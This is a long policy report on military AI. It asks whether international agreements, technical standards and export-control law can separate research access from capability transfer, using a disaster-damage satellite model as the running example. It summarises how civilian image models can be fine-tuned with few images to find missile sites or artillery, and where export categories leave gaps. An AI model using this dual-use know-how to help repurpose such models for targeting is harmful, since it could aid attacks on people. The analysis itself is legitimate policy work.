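# International standards for responsible military AI, and whether they could separate research access from capability transfer

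## Military AI, standards, and the kinds of knowledge that can be shared

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. Since 2023, governments have signed several non-binding agreements on using it responsibly, in which they encourage one another to share what they know about testing and safety. The same governments enforce export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software and know-how abroad. Officials who take both the agreements and the controls seriously have to decide, for each request, what to share and with whom.

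Suppose a university in an earthquake-prone country asks a foreign laboratory for a model that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster and marks the damaged buildings. The university wants to test the model on local housing before rescuers rely on it, but with some further training the same model may be able to find artillery. The UN already uses similar tools for disaster response. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Colombia in August 2026, the UN's World Food Programme used one to check 2.1 million buildings in under five hours, and WFP (2026) puts the cost at less than $20. The UN's satellite centre has used another since late 2025, in nine countries so far, according to UN Global Pulse, the UN initiative that helped build it.

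### One model, two uses

Whether a satellite-image model could be adapted to find artillery depends first on the resolution of its images. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for environmental and humanitarian groups that works at ten metres per pixel. A self-propelled howitzer is about seven metres long, so it would fit inside one pixel. In xBD, the best-known public dataset of building damage, the resolution is 0.3 metres, and the same howitzer would span more than twenty pixels. This makes a model trained on xBD a plausible starting point for finding artillery, unlike one trained only on the coarser images.

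Even with sharp pictures, civilian models do badly on military targets until someone retrains them. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on drone and ground video of people, vans, tanks and howitzers. The best scored 29 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The task was easy in one respect, because the testers grouped vans, tanks and howitzers as "vehicle".

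Retraining a model can take little data, though. Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *MilChat*, took a small public model that handles images and text and trained it further on 301 pictures, of which 101 showed surface-to-air missile sites. The coordinates came from a file that satellite-imagery enthusiasts had put online. The new model found over 80% of the missile sites in the test images, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be lower in the field, because two thirds of the test images contained a missile site and almost no patch of the earth's surface does. The scores imply about three false alarms per hundred civilian images, so a search through 10,000 images with ten sites among them would turn up eight sites and some 300 false alarms. Missile sites should also be easier to find than guns, because they are larger and stay in one place.

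Battle damage assessment, which means checking whether a strike destroyed its target, is another military use, and one closer to the university's purpose. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022), a literature search for a US defence information centre, included work on hurricanes and earthquakes because the techniques might carry over. They seem to, based on *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2025), which tested four networks from the winning entry in a disaster-mapping competition on 6,310 buildings in the Ukrainian city of Mariupol. The best result for sorting buildings into two damage categories was 86% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on each category. The aim was to direct aid, and one co-author works for the Italian Red Cross, but an artillery commander could use the same map.

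A detector is only one part of a targeting system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one such system, which US forces use. Vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone feeds. An operator then picks one, compares the aircraft and weapons within reach, orders the strike and watches the result. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war in Iran. The university's model would supply at most one part of such a system, and a country without the other parts would gain much less from it.

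Dual-use technology is useful for both civilian and military ends, a definition that Acton applies to uranium and plutonium in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. Military organisations also build technology for civilian purposes. According to the US Department of Defense's 2019 *Eye In the Sky* announcement, a Pentagon unit led the team that built xBD for disaster relief, and offered an additional award to competitors who published their models. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models make civilian technology cheaper to repurpose, which makes it harder for one state to judge another's intentions from what it builds. Definitions of military functions also differ. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that some include disaster response while others cover only battlefield engagements, so an army's flood map would count as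 military AI only under a broader definition.

Research access is access to a model, data, code, a method or an expert, given so that the recipient can study, test or improve safety. A capability transfer is the sharing of things or know-how that lets the recipient do something militarily important that it could otherwise do only later, at greater cost, or not at all. Diversion is the use of something shared for a purpose, or by a party, other than the one agreed.

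Diversion and capability transfer can occur separately. If the university passes the model to an artillery regiment that already has a better one, it has diverted the model but transferred no capability. If an army openly asks for help with target detection and gets it, the army gains capability without anyone breaking a promise. Rules are hard to write because a single act can be both research access and a capability transfer.

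### Four kinds of instrument

People use the word "standard" loosely for several instruments that differ in who writes them and in what happens to those who ignore them.

The existing agreements on responsible military AI are political declarations, which ministers and diplomats write and governments endorse. They create no legal duty, so a government that ignores one may lose face and the trust of the other signatories, but no court will hear a complaint. The Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, cited by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, is also a political declaration. In it, ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed shared aims without undertaking any joint work.

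Committees of engineers, mostly from companies and national standards bodies, write technical standards under organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They set requirements that a tester can check, such as "The model shall find 90% of the collapsed buildings in the reference images" rather than "the model shall be reliable". Compliance is voluntary until a law, contract or buyer demands it, after which a product that fails loses its certificate or its sale. World Trade Organization rules add some force by requiring members to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

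A treaty is an agreement that states negotiate and ratify, and that binds them under international law. If one state breaches it, the others have grounds to protest, retaliate or leave, but no police force can make that state comply. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

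Export controls are national law, even where allies have agreed on which items to control. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List, and an exporter who ignores it can face fines, a ban on exporting, or prison.

A laboratory that sends the model without a licence it needed may have committed a crime, while refusing the university would at worst mean ignoring a declaration. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise refusal whenever the law is unclear, and no declaration that encourages sharing changes that advice.

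### What there is to share

An image model is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The finished model is a file of these weights. The largest version of OlmoEarth's main network has 300 million of them, which would fit on a memory stick.

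Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples. The weights already respond to edges, shadows and the outlines of roofs, and most of that remains useful for a new task, which is why 301 images were enough for Köksal and Alatan.

The laboratory could offer the university seven things, listed here roughly from least to most enabling: a published idea, a test method, a dataset, source code, hosted access, model weights, and working time with experienced engineers.

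Nobody can withdraw a published idea, and a recipient with the necessary people and computers can use it to build something. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in China introduced residual networks, a design in which each block adds its input to its output. Ten years later the simplest of the four networks in the Mariupol study used that design.

A test method lets the recipient measure how well a model works. An aid agency can use it to decide whether to trust a damage map, or an army whether to trust a detector. Like anything else that is published, it cannot be withdrawn afterward, but it is of little use to someone who has no model to test.

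Recipients can use a dataset to train a new model or fine-tune an existing one. The xBD collection contained about 700,000 labelled buildings, and Knight counts more than 2,000 submissions to the competition that used it. The owner of a dataset can end a recipient's right to use it, but this does not remove the copies the recipient already has.

Source code is the program that defines a model and trains it. Having the code saves the recipient from designing a network from scratch, as the competition winner's code did for Risso and colleagues, but code without weights or data can't produce damage maps. Copies of code are as hard to recall as copies of data.

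Hosted access means the recipient uses the model over a network while the owner keeps the weights. The university uploads images and gets damage maps back. This is the easiest kind of sharing to stop because the owner can watch the requests, limit them and close the account, though it can't take back maps already delivered. Acton describes a nuclear parallel in which enrichment plants in the United States and France run centrifuges from the European consortium Urenco under a "black box" arrangement that keeps the classified design from the operators. But an AI model's answers can help build another model. Köksal and Alatan trained their missile-site model partly on text from GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model.

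Anyone who has a model's weights can run it unobserved and fine-tune it for other purposes, and once the weights are public, no one can recall them. Herzog and colleagues published OlmoEarth's weights, code and training data under a licence that restricts military use. The licence may give them a legal claim against a violator they can identify, but it gives them no way to switch the model off.

Visitors who work alongside a laboratory's experienced engineers pick up tacit knowledge that documents don't contain, such as which labels to distrust, why a training run failed, and when a convincing map is wrong. Afterwards the recipient may be able to build the next model as well as run the present one. The visitors keep what they learned even if the laboratory ends the visits. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, traces the Maven software to this sort of contact between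 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and commercial software and AI companies during a series of exercises. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people in the corps could match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

The order is rough and can be wrong for a particular recipient. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Such images are scarce, and their own dataset is available only to their project partners. An army that lacks these images would probably gain more from a few thousand labelled pictures of howitzers than from the weights of another civilian detector, even though weights rank higher on the list. The order also depends on the recipient's staff. A university with no machine-learning engineers can do little with source code but a good deal with a hosted model, while a well-staffed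 military laboratory might prefer the code.

The question is whether a rule could admit most beneficial requests and stop most dangerous ones. To be worth having, it must do much better than refusing every request, which would prevent all dangerous transfers but block beneficial ones, or granting every request, which would meet all beneficial requests but allow dangerous transfers. Officials from different governments would also need to reach the same decision in most cases when applying it to the same request, even though they distrust each other and cannot see each other's intelligence.

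## What existing agreements on responsible military AI require

An official considering a request like the university's can consult several recent international texts. The United States drafted one in 2023, three summits have produced three more, and UN member states have voted on a resolution every autumn since 2024. Diplomats have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human intervention once someone activates them. The texts go into some detail about how armed forces should use AI, and they encourage governments to share knowledge, but they contain very little about when to refuse.

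### The US-led declaration

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures for the endorsing governments to apply in their own armed forces. They should review whether their military AI is lawful, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, reduce unintended bias, and train the people who use or approve a system not to trust it blindly. They should give each system "explicit, well-defined uses" and test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that the learning has not damaged any critical safety feature. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

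None of the measures sets a threshold. The governments call for "appropriate and rigorous testing", but an army could claim to have done that after trying a howitzer detector on only fifty pictures. For transparency, they ask that "relevant defense personnel" be able to audit a system's data sources and design, which means each army's own staff, not a foreign partner's.

The governments used firmer language for six follow-up pledges, which they say they "will" carry out. Two of these concern sharing: the endorsers will release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, and they will keep discussing with one another how military AI is developed, deployed and used. The State Department went further in a statement quoted in The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, calling the Declaration a basis for "exchanging best practices and building states' capacities".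 Discussions about how a capability is developed could easily extend to training methods and data sources, and the Declaration doesn't rule this out. It doesn't list anything that states should withhold or any class of recipient they should exclude.

The United States launched the Declaration in February 2023 and reissued it that November with its first co-signatories. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November, according to the Lieber Institute's article of the same name. The Potomac Officers Club (2023), in *State Department*, reported an official count of 47 soon afterwards. Early endorsers included Britain, Japan, Singapore and Libya. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the document as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation.

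The Declaration's standing in Washington is now weak. The endorsers held one plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security. The US military's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" as the limit. The Declaration has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so the endorsements appear to stand, including the American one, although nobody is convening the endorsers. A government that follows the "any lawful use" standard would still carry out the legal reviews, but it could drop the measures on bias, senior oversight and testing without breaking any rule, because they go beyond what the law clearly demands.

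### Three summits, with fewer signatures at the last

The Netherlands and South Korea started the other main series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies, universities and campaign groups attend along with governments. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. The United States endorsed both documents, but China endorsed only the first.

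Neither the United States nor China signed "Pathways to Action", the text from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states present, 35 endorsed it at the summit, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

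Of the 45 endorsers on Spain's list, 24 are NATO members, which already have other ways to share military know-how with one another. Four are in Africa and three in Latin America. France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed endorsers. Poland and the three Baltic states are missing, but all four co-sponsored the UN's resolution on military AI a few months earlier, so absence does not always mean opposition to the subject. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. That is discouraging for supporters of a standard on sharing, which would have to be much more concrete than the A Coruña text.

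The Seoul Blueprint calls for strong controls to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI, and says those controls should not undermine fair access to the benefits of AI outside the military. This is close to the distinction that the university's request depends on. But the Blueprint does not define an irresponsible actor or a harmful capability, and the later A Coruña text, though presented as building on the Blueprint, does not repeat the passage.

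### What the A Coruña text contains on sharing

The A Coruña text, as published by REAIM, has 28 numbered paragraphs. Seven are introductory, and in the rest the endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", to take various actions. This wording is weaker than the "will" of the Political Declaration, because a state can endorse the text and still decline everything it invites stakeholders to do.

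Much of the content covers what governments should do domestically, and it is more specific than the Declaration. Governments should assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before they deploy it, and update the assessment as conditions change. They should keep audit trails, report incidents and consider naming a senior official for responsible AI. They should make testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV, which shows that a system works as it should) part of procurement, and certify systems "where appropriate". The text also allows for AI progress that outpaces testing, up to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

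Sharing comes up in paragraphs 6, 23, 24 and 25.

| Paragraph | What the endorsers ask for | Limits on it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Cooperation and knowledge-sharing, so that all regions can write policies and support responsible design, development, testing and use | None |
| 23(a) | Information on national policies and oversight, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments | Voluntary; "appropriate" information; consistent with national security |
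| 23(b) | Joint seminars, table-top exercises, workshops and lessons learned | Voluntary, as appropriate |
| 23(c) | Visits or exchanges at facilities and centres of excellence | Voluntary; feasible; consistent with national security |
| 24 | Capacity-building, through regional centres, knowledge hubs, directories of contacts and "technology cooperation" | Must take account of national contexts, needs and levels of development |
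| 25 | Work with industry and academia on foundational research, including interpretability and robustness | None |

Paragraph 23 lists confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of one state misreading another. Paragraph 25 refers to interpretability research, which aims to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Robustness research aims to keep a model working when its inputs differ from its training data.

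The security condition is oddly placed. It applies to policy documents and review methods, which are among the least enabling things a government could hand over. It also applies to visits, which makes sense because visitors pick up tacit knowledge. But it does not apply to "technology cooperation", the one phrase broad enough to cover code, weights or a finished system. That phrase's only qualification, about levels of development and "existing asymmetries", is if anything a reason to give more to states that have less. The drafters may have assumed that export law would restrict anything dangerous, but they did not write that down.

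An army might ask a foreign defence ministry for help reviewing a target detector. A legal review determines whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and a central question is whether it can tell soldiers from civilians. Paragraph 23(a) covers the review method, meaning the questions a reviewer asks and the evidence that counts as an answer. Publishing that method would do little to strengthen anyone's military. The army would probably learn more from a completed review of the ministry's own detector, which may record how often it fails in fog, in cities or against camouflage. The army might then ask for the software that measured those failures, and later for an engineer to help fix them. The ministry could describe any of this as capacity-building under paragraph 24. At some point the help becomes a capability transfer, but the text does not define that point.

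The text includes the phrase "where consistent with national security", and each government decides for itself what that means. One ministry could approve an engineer's visit and another could refuse it, both citing the phrase and both complying with the text. The phrase protects governments that don't want to be pushed into sharing, but it is nearly useless as a rule for getting two governments to decide the same request the same way.

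Other paragraphs come closer to limiting transfers. In paragraph 17, the endorsers call for stronger protection of data confidentiality, including against terrorist groups. This covers theft and tampering, but not a government's decision to share its data. In paragraph 8, they call for compliance with international law, which forbids a state from knowingly helping another commit a wrongful act. That could bar help to an army known to be shelling hospitals, but it would not settle whether a state may help an army with a clean record and unknown plans.

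Paragraph 15 may be the most useful of the three. It calls for testers to associate each system with the "defined use cases" for which they have tested it. If the laboratory's model were certified only for finding collapsed buildings, an inspector could show that a regiment using it to look for guns was outside the certificate. The drafters wanted the clause for reliability, since a model can fail badly on a task nobody tested. A standard on sharing could borrow it to define diversion, but would also need a clause on who may receive the system, which paragraph 15 lacks.

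So none of the 28 paragraphs identifies anything that a state must not share. The Global Commission on REAIM does not seem to have filled the gap either. The Dutch government launched the commission at the 2023 summit to write guidance for the process, with HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, as its secretariat. The A Coruña text refers to the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, which appeared in September 2025 (HCSS, 2026). RSIS lists five core recommendations from the report, none of which limits sharing. The A Coruña summit took up two of them: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

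It left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge for "capability and capacity building". RSIS attributes the last two omissions to the cost of new institutions. A network set up partly to build capability would have needed a rule on what to share and with whom, even more than the summits do.

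### The UN resolutions and the Geneva exchanges

REAIM's founders raised military AI at the UN because many governments had not taken part in the summits. General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, but the Assembly can use them to order reports and meetings. In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, it asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons.

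The resulting UN report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), drew on submissions from 31 member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had brought in 73 a year earlier, as noted in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They take the gap as a sign that states' positions on military AI in general are less developed than their positions on autonomous weapons.

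Many of the governments that did reply worried that AI would widen the technological gap between states. They put international assistance, capacity-building and the exchange of good practices among eleven priorities for future talks. Limits on transfer are not among the eleven, though the replies did mention malicious use as a danger. Many governments also wanted rules about how armed forces apply AI rather than about the technology itself. That preference is reasonable because AI has so many civilian uses, but a rule on use binds only the army that fires the weapon. Covering the laboratory that supplied the model years earlier would require a separate rule.

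The Assembly adopted the next resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025. The UN recorded 167 votes in favour, five against and five abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. China neither voted against nor abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that its delegation objected that the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime". The resolution mainly served to call a three-day meeting. According to a UN transcript, one of the sponsors said when introducing the draft that they wanted a "gradual step by step approach" and did not presume a fixed endpoint.

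States met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes expert briefings on targeting systems, including Maven, and on software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measures. Participants did not reach consensus on measures, though most thought further talks would be useful.

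Those talks may now become more regular. On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted for a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The full Assembly votes separately after the committee. A regular dialogue would at least give diplomats somewhere to negotiate a rule on sharing, which the informal exchanges were too short to allow. But the committee vote is weak evidence that states would agree on such a rule, because a government gives up little by voting for a meeting.

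UNIDIR opened a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October it announced a forum within the centre for governments, companies and researchers working on military AI. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The United States and China both helped fund the centre, even though the United States stayed away from the Geneva meeting and China did not join the A Coruña text.

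UNIDIR's planned framework for industry could matter more for transfer, since companies hold most of the models that anyone would want to share. UNIDIR (2026) launched it at A Coruña with the UN's human rights office as a set of voluntary guidelines. Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the first collaborators, and UNIDIR was still looking for more. In October Geiss still described the framework as work in progress. It is meant to help companies build systems that are reliable and that armed forces can use lawfully. At a closed meeting before the launch, company representatives also discussed "misuse pathways", the ways someone might use a product to cause harm. If the finished guidelines covered customer screening, they would be the first text in this group to deal directly with who receives a system, but a company that skipped the screening would face no penalty under them because they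 are voluntary.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons are older and more formal, and they have come closer to producing an instrument. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an outcome. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

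Bruun and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 the experts had agreed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Support was growing for a two-tier scheme in which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and place limits and requirements on all the others. Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" for what an operator must retain. States disagreed on whether existing law requires such control, and on what counts as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Many others thought that selecting a target includes identifying it, and that listing identification separately would narrow the talks too much.

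The experts' draft has five headings: what the weapons are, how humanitarian law applies, prohibitions and regulations, other measures for complying with that law, and accountability. Transfer is not among them, so a state could give a rival the software for a lawful autonomous weapon without breaching a treaty that followed these headings. Some governments brought up the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups at a separate meeting in New York in May 2025, which they welcomed partly because the Geneva talks concentrate on humanitarian law.

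The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with states agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but making no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), another Associated Press report. The chair, Julien Thöni, went further in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), saying that states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers led to the weaker wording, which leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

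This result could also affect the broader talks on military AI. Before the A Coruña summit, Just Security predicted that a weak outcome in the autonomous-weapons talks would bring loud calls to move the treaty to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. It thought states would then be unlikely to start another formal process there on military AI in general. The new mandate is stronger than a plain extension but weaker than an order to negotiate a treaty, so it is unclear whether the prediction applies. If it does, states would have to delay a rule on sharing or pursue it through the summits or UNIDIR's forum.

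### Technical standards

Testers could not use any existing agreement to pass or fail a system. Technical standards for military AI are at an early stage, and the most developed ones come from the civilian sector.

NATO adopted six principles for its members' military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage the system. The principles resemble the Political Declaration and are no easier to test. In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board therefore began work on a certification standard that companies and military bodies could use to check projects against the principles. A buyer could then rely on a certificate showing that an ally's detector had passed an agreed procedure, which could reduce the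 need to share the detector's weights or training data.

NATO's six principles do not cover transfer. The alliance restricts what leaves it through its rules on classified information, which require the consent of the member that produced a secret before anyone passes it to an outsider. Because these rules depend on how a document is marked, they would stop an officer from giving away a classified test report but not an unclassified model, even if the model were more useful to an artillery commander.

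The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, has addressed defence more directly. In 2024, one of its research groups published a framework on human decision-making for autonomous and intelligent defence systems. It helps developers and commanders work out who decides what at each stage of a system's life, from concept to retirement. The framework is guidance, and no auditor certifies compliance with it.

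The same body's standard 7001, from 2021, is not specific to defence but is easier to test. It sets out graded levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. Investigators, for instance, need records from which they can reconstruct what a system did, and an assessor can check whether those records exist. This transparency is a risk for military systems, because an enemy could use a log detailed enough to explain why a system failed to detect a howitzer to learn how to hide one. The standard was not written to settle which foreign partners may read such logs.

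ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard a company is most likely to mention when it advertises certified AI. It applies to an organisation's management, so an auditor checks that the organisation has a policy on AI, assesses risks and the effects on people, assigns responsibilities, keeps records, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. The auditor does not measure a model's accuracy, so a company could hold a valid certificate while selling a detector as weak on military targets as those in the Liezenga trial.

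ISO/IEC 42001 comes a little closer to addressing capability transfer than the others. It includes controls on relations with suppliers and customers, and on keeping a system's use within its intended purpose. A company could build customer screening on these controls. But the standard does not require the company to ask whether a university shares a building with a weapons laboratory, or to refuse a sale if it does, so two certified companies could treat the same university differently.

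The European Union has gone further than any of these bodies by putting requirements for AI into law, but the EU AI Act of 2024 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of the technology or who uses it. A model sold to both aid agencies and armies stays under the Act. If it helps decide where to send emergency services first, it probably counts as high-risk, and its maker would have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight. If the same company retrained the model to find artillery and sold that version only to armies, the Act would not apply to that version. The Act does not restrict the export of either version, because exports fall under export law.

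## How export law separates open research from controlled technology

Export law already separates research from controlled technology, and the laboratory's lawyers would apply it to the university's request before anyone consulted the A Coruña text. They would first check whether the knowledge is public or soon will be. If so, the law mostly doesn't restrict it, however useful it might be to an army.

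### Exemptions for public knowledge and basic science

Many exporting countries take their control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has agreed since 1996 on which arms and dual-use goods to control. The United States, Russia, India and most of the EU belong to it, but China does not. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member decides for itself which exports to license. Members have found it harder to agree on new entries since Russia invaded Ukraine.

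The lists cover goods, software and "technology". The members define technology as the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, whether it comes through documents, training or advice. A note to the dual-use list exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information an inventor needs for a patent application.

Technology is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on sharing it further, and copyright doesn't count as a restriction. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A mathematician's research into why large networks cope with unfamiliar images would qualify, but the university's work would not, because it wants to know whether rescuers can rely on a map. Most safety testing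 has a similar practical aim, so it depends on the public-domain exemption, which protects the results only once the tester makes them public.

A licence that restricts military use, like OlmoEarth's, probably leaves the public-domain exemption intact as long as anyone may pass the files on. If a developer also forbade passing the files to armies, a lawyer could argue that the model was no longer in the public domain, so the stricter licence could leave the developer with weaker legal protection.

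The exemptions matter only for things the lists cover, and the Wassenaar lists have no general entry for AI models. Members can add their own entries. In January 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security created a temporary category, which it later renewed, for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. But the category covered only software with a specific set of features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object. A programmer could train the same network from a command line and stay outside the category. The laboratory's finished damage model, sent without such a training tool, would also have been outside it.

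American law exempts more applied research than the Wassenaar note does. The Export Administration Regulations, which the bureau enforces, exclude "fundamental research", meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Research with a practical aim can qualify. A sponsor may review a draft to protect a patent or catch its own trade secrets, but the research doesn't qualify if the sponsor can veto publication.

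This fundamental research exclusion covers a project's results but not the controlled items that go into it. If the laboratory needs a licence to lend the university unpublished weights, it still needs one when the university plans to publish everything it learns from them. The exclusion therefore does little to ease research access to closed models, which safety researchers may need to study.

### Visitors, end uses and advice

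Under the US rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. That person's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an Iranian-born engineer who has since become Canadian counts as Canadian. US permanent residents and people with asylum in the United States don't count as foreign nationals under the rule.

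Researchers can go to prison for sharing controlled data. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of offences that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from a US Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth could not rely on the usual freedom of university research because the charges came under the separate, stricter rules for arms and the project's contract restricted the data.

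End-use controls require a licence because of who will use an item and for what, even if the item is not on a control list. The American controls apply when an exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which includes awareness that it is highly probable. They are especially broad for military-intelligence units in countries such as China and Russia. These units are defined to include reconnaissance organisations, so the controls would probably cover a unit that used the damage model to look for guns.

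The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a similar control, but its military part is narrower. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities warn that it may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must tell the authorities. "Military end use" mostly means building the item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. Installing the laboratory's model in a howitzer's fire-control computer would therefore count, but an army analyst running it on an ordinary laptop might not. The military part also hardly applies if the university's country is under no arms embargo.

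The same regulation controls technical assistance, which includes advice, training and passing on working knowledge or skills. It applies when Europeans help someone abroad or help a visitor to the EU who lives elsewhere. The second case is the nearest European equivalent to a deemed export, though it depends on residence rather than citizenship. The control covers only assistance related to listed items, and only for the dangerous end uses. It also exempts public information and basic research. Unless national law was stricter, it would not cover an engineer who spent a week helping a foreign team improve an unlisted satellite model.

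### The Corson report and the choice of classification

The American exclusion grew out of a Cold War dispute. In August 1982 the Department of Defense objected to unclassified papers that researchers were about to present at an optics conference in San Diego, and they withdrew more than 100 of them. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson published *Scientific Communication and National Security*.

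The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of Western technology, but that very little of it had come through open science. It wanted the government to classify the few dangerous projects and leave nearly everything else alone. Between the two it allowed for a small grey area, where the government could restrict unclassified university research if the technology met all four of these conditions:

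- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of process or production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other friendly sources have equally secure controls.

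Even then the restrictions would be mild. The government could keep nationals of certain countries from working directly on a project it funded. It could also ask to see a manuscript when it was submitted to the journal, and would have 60 days to seek changes.

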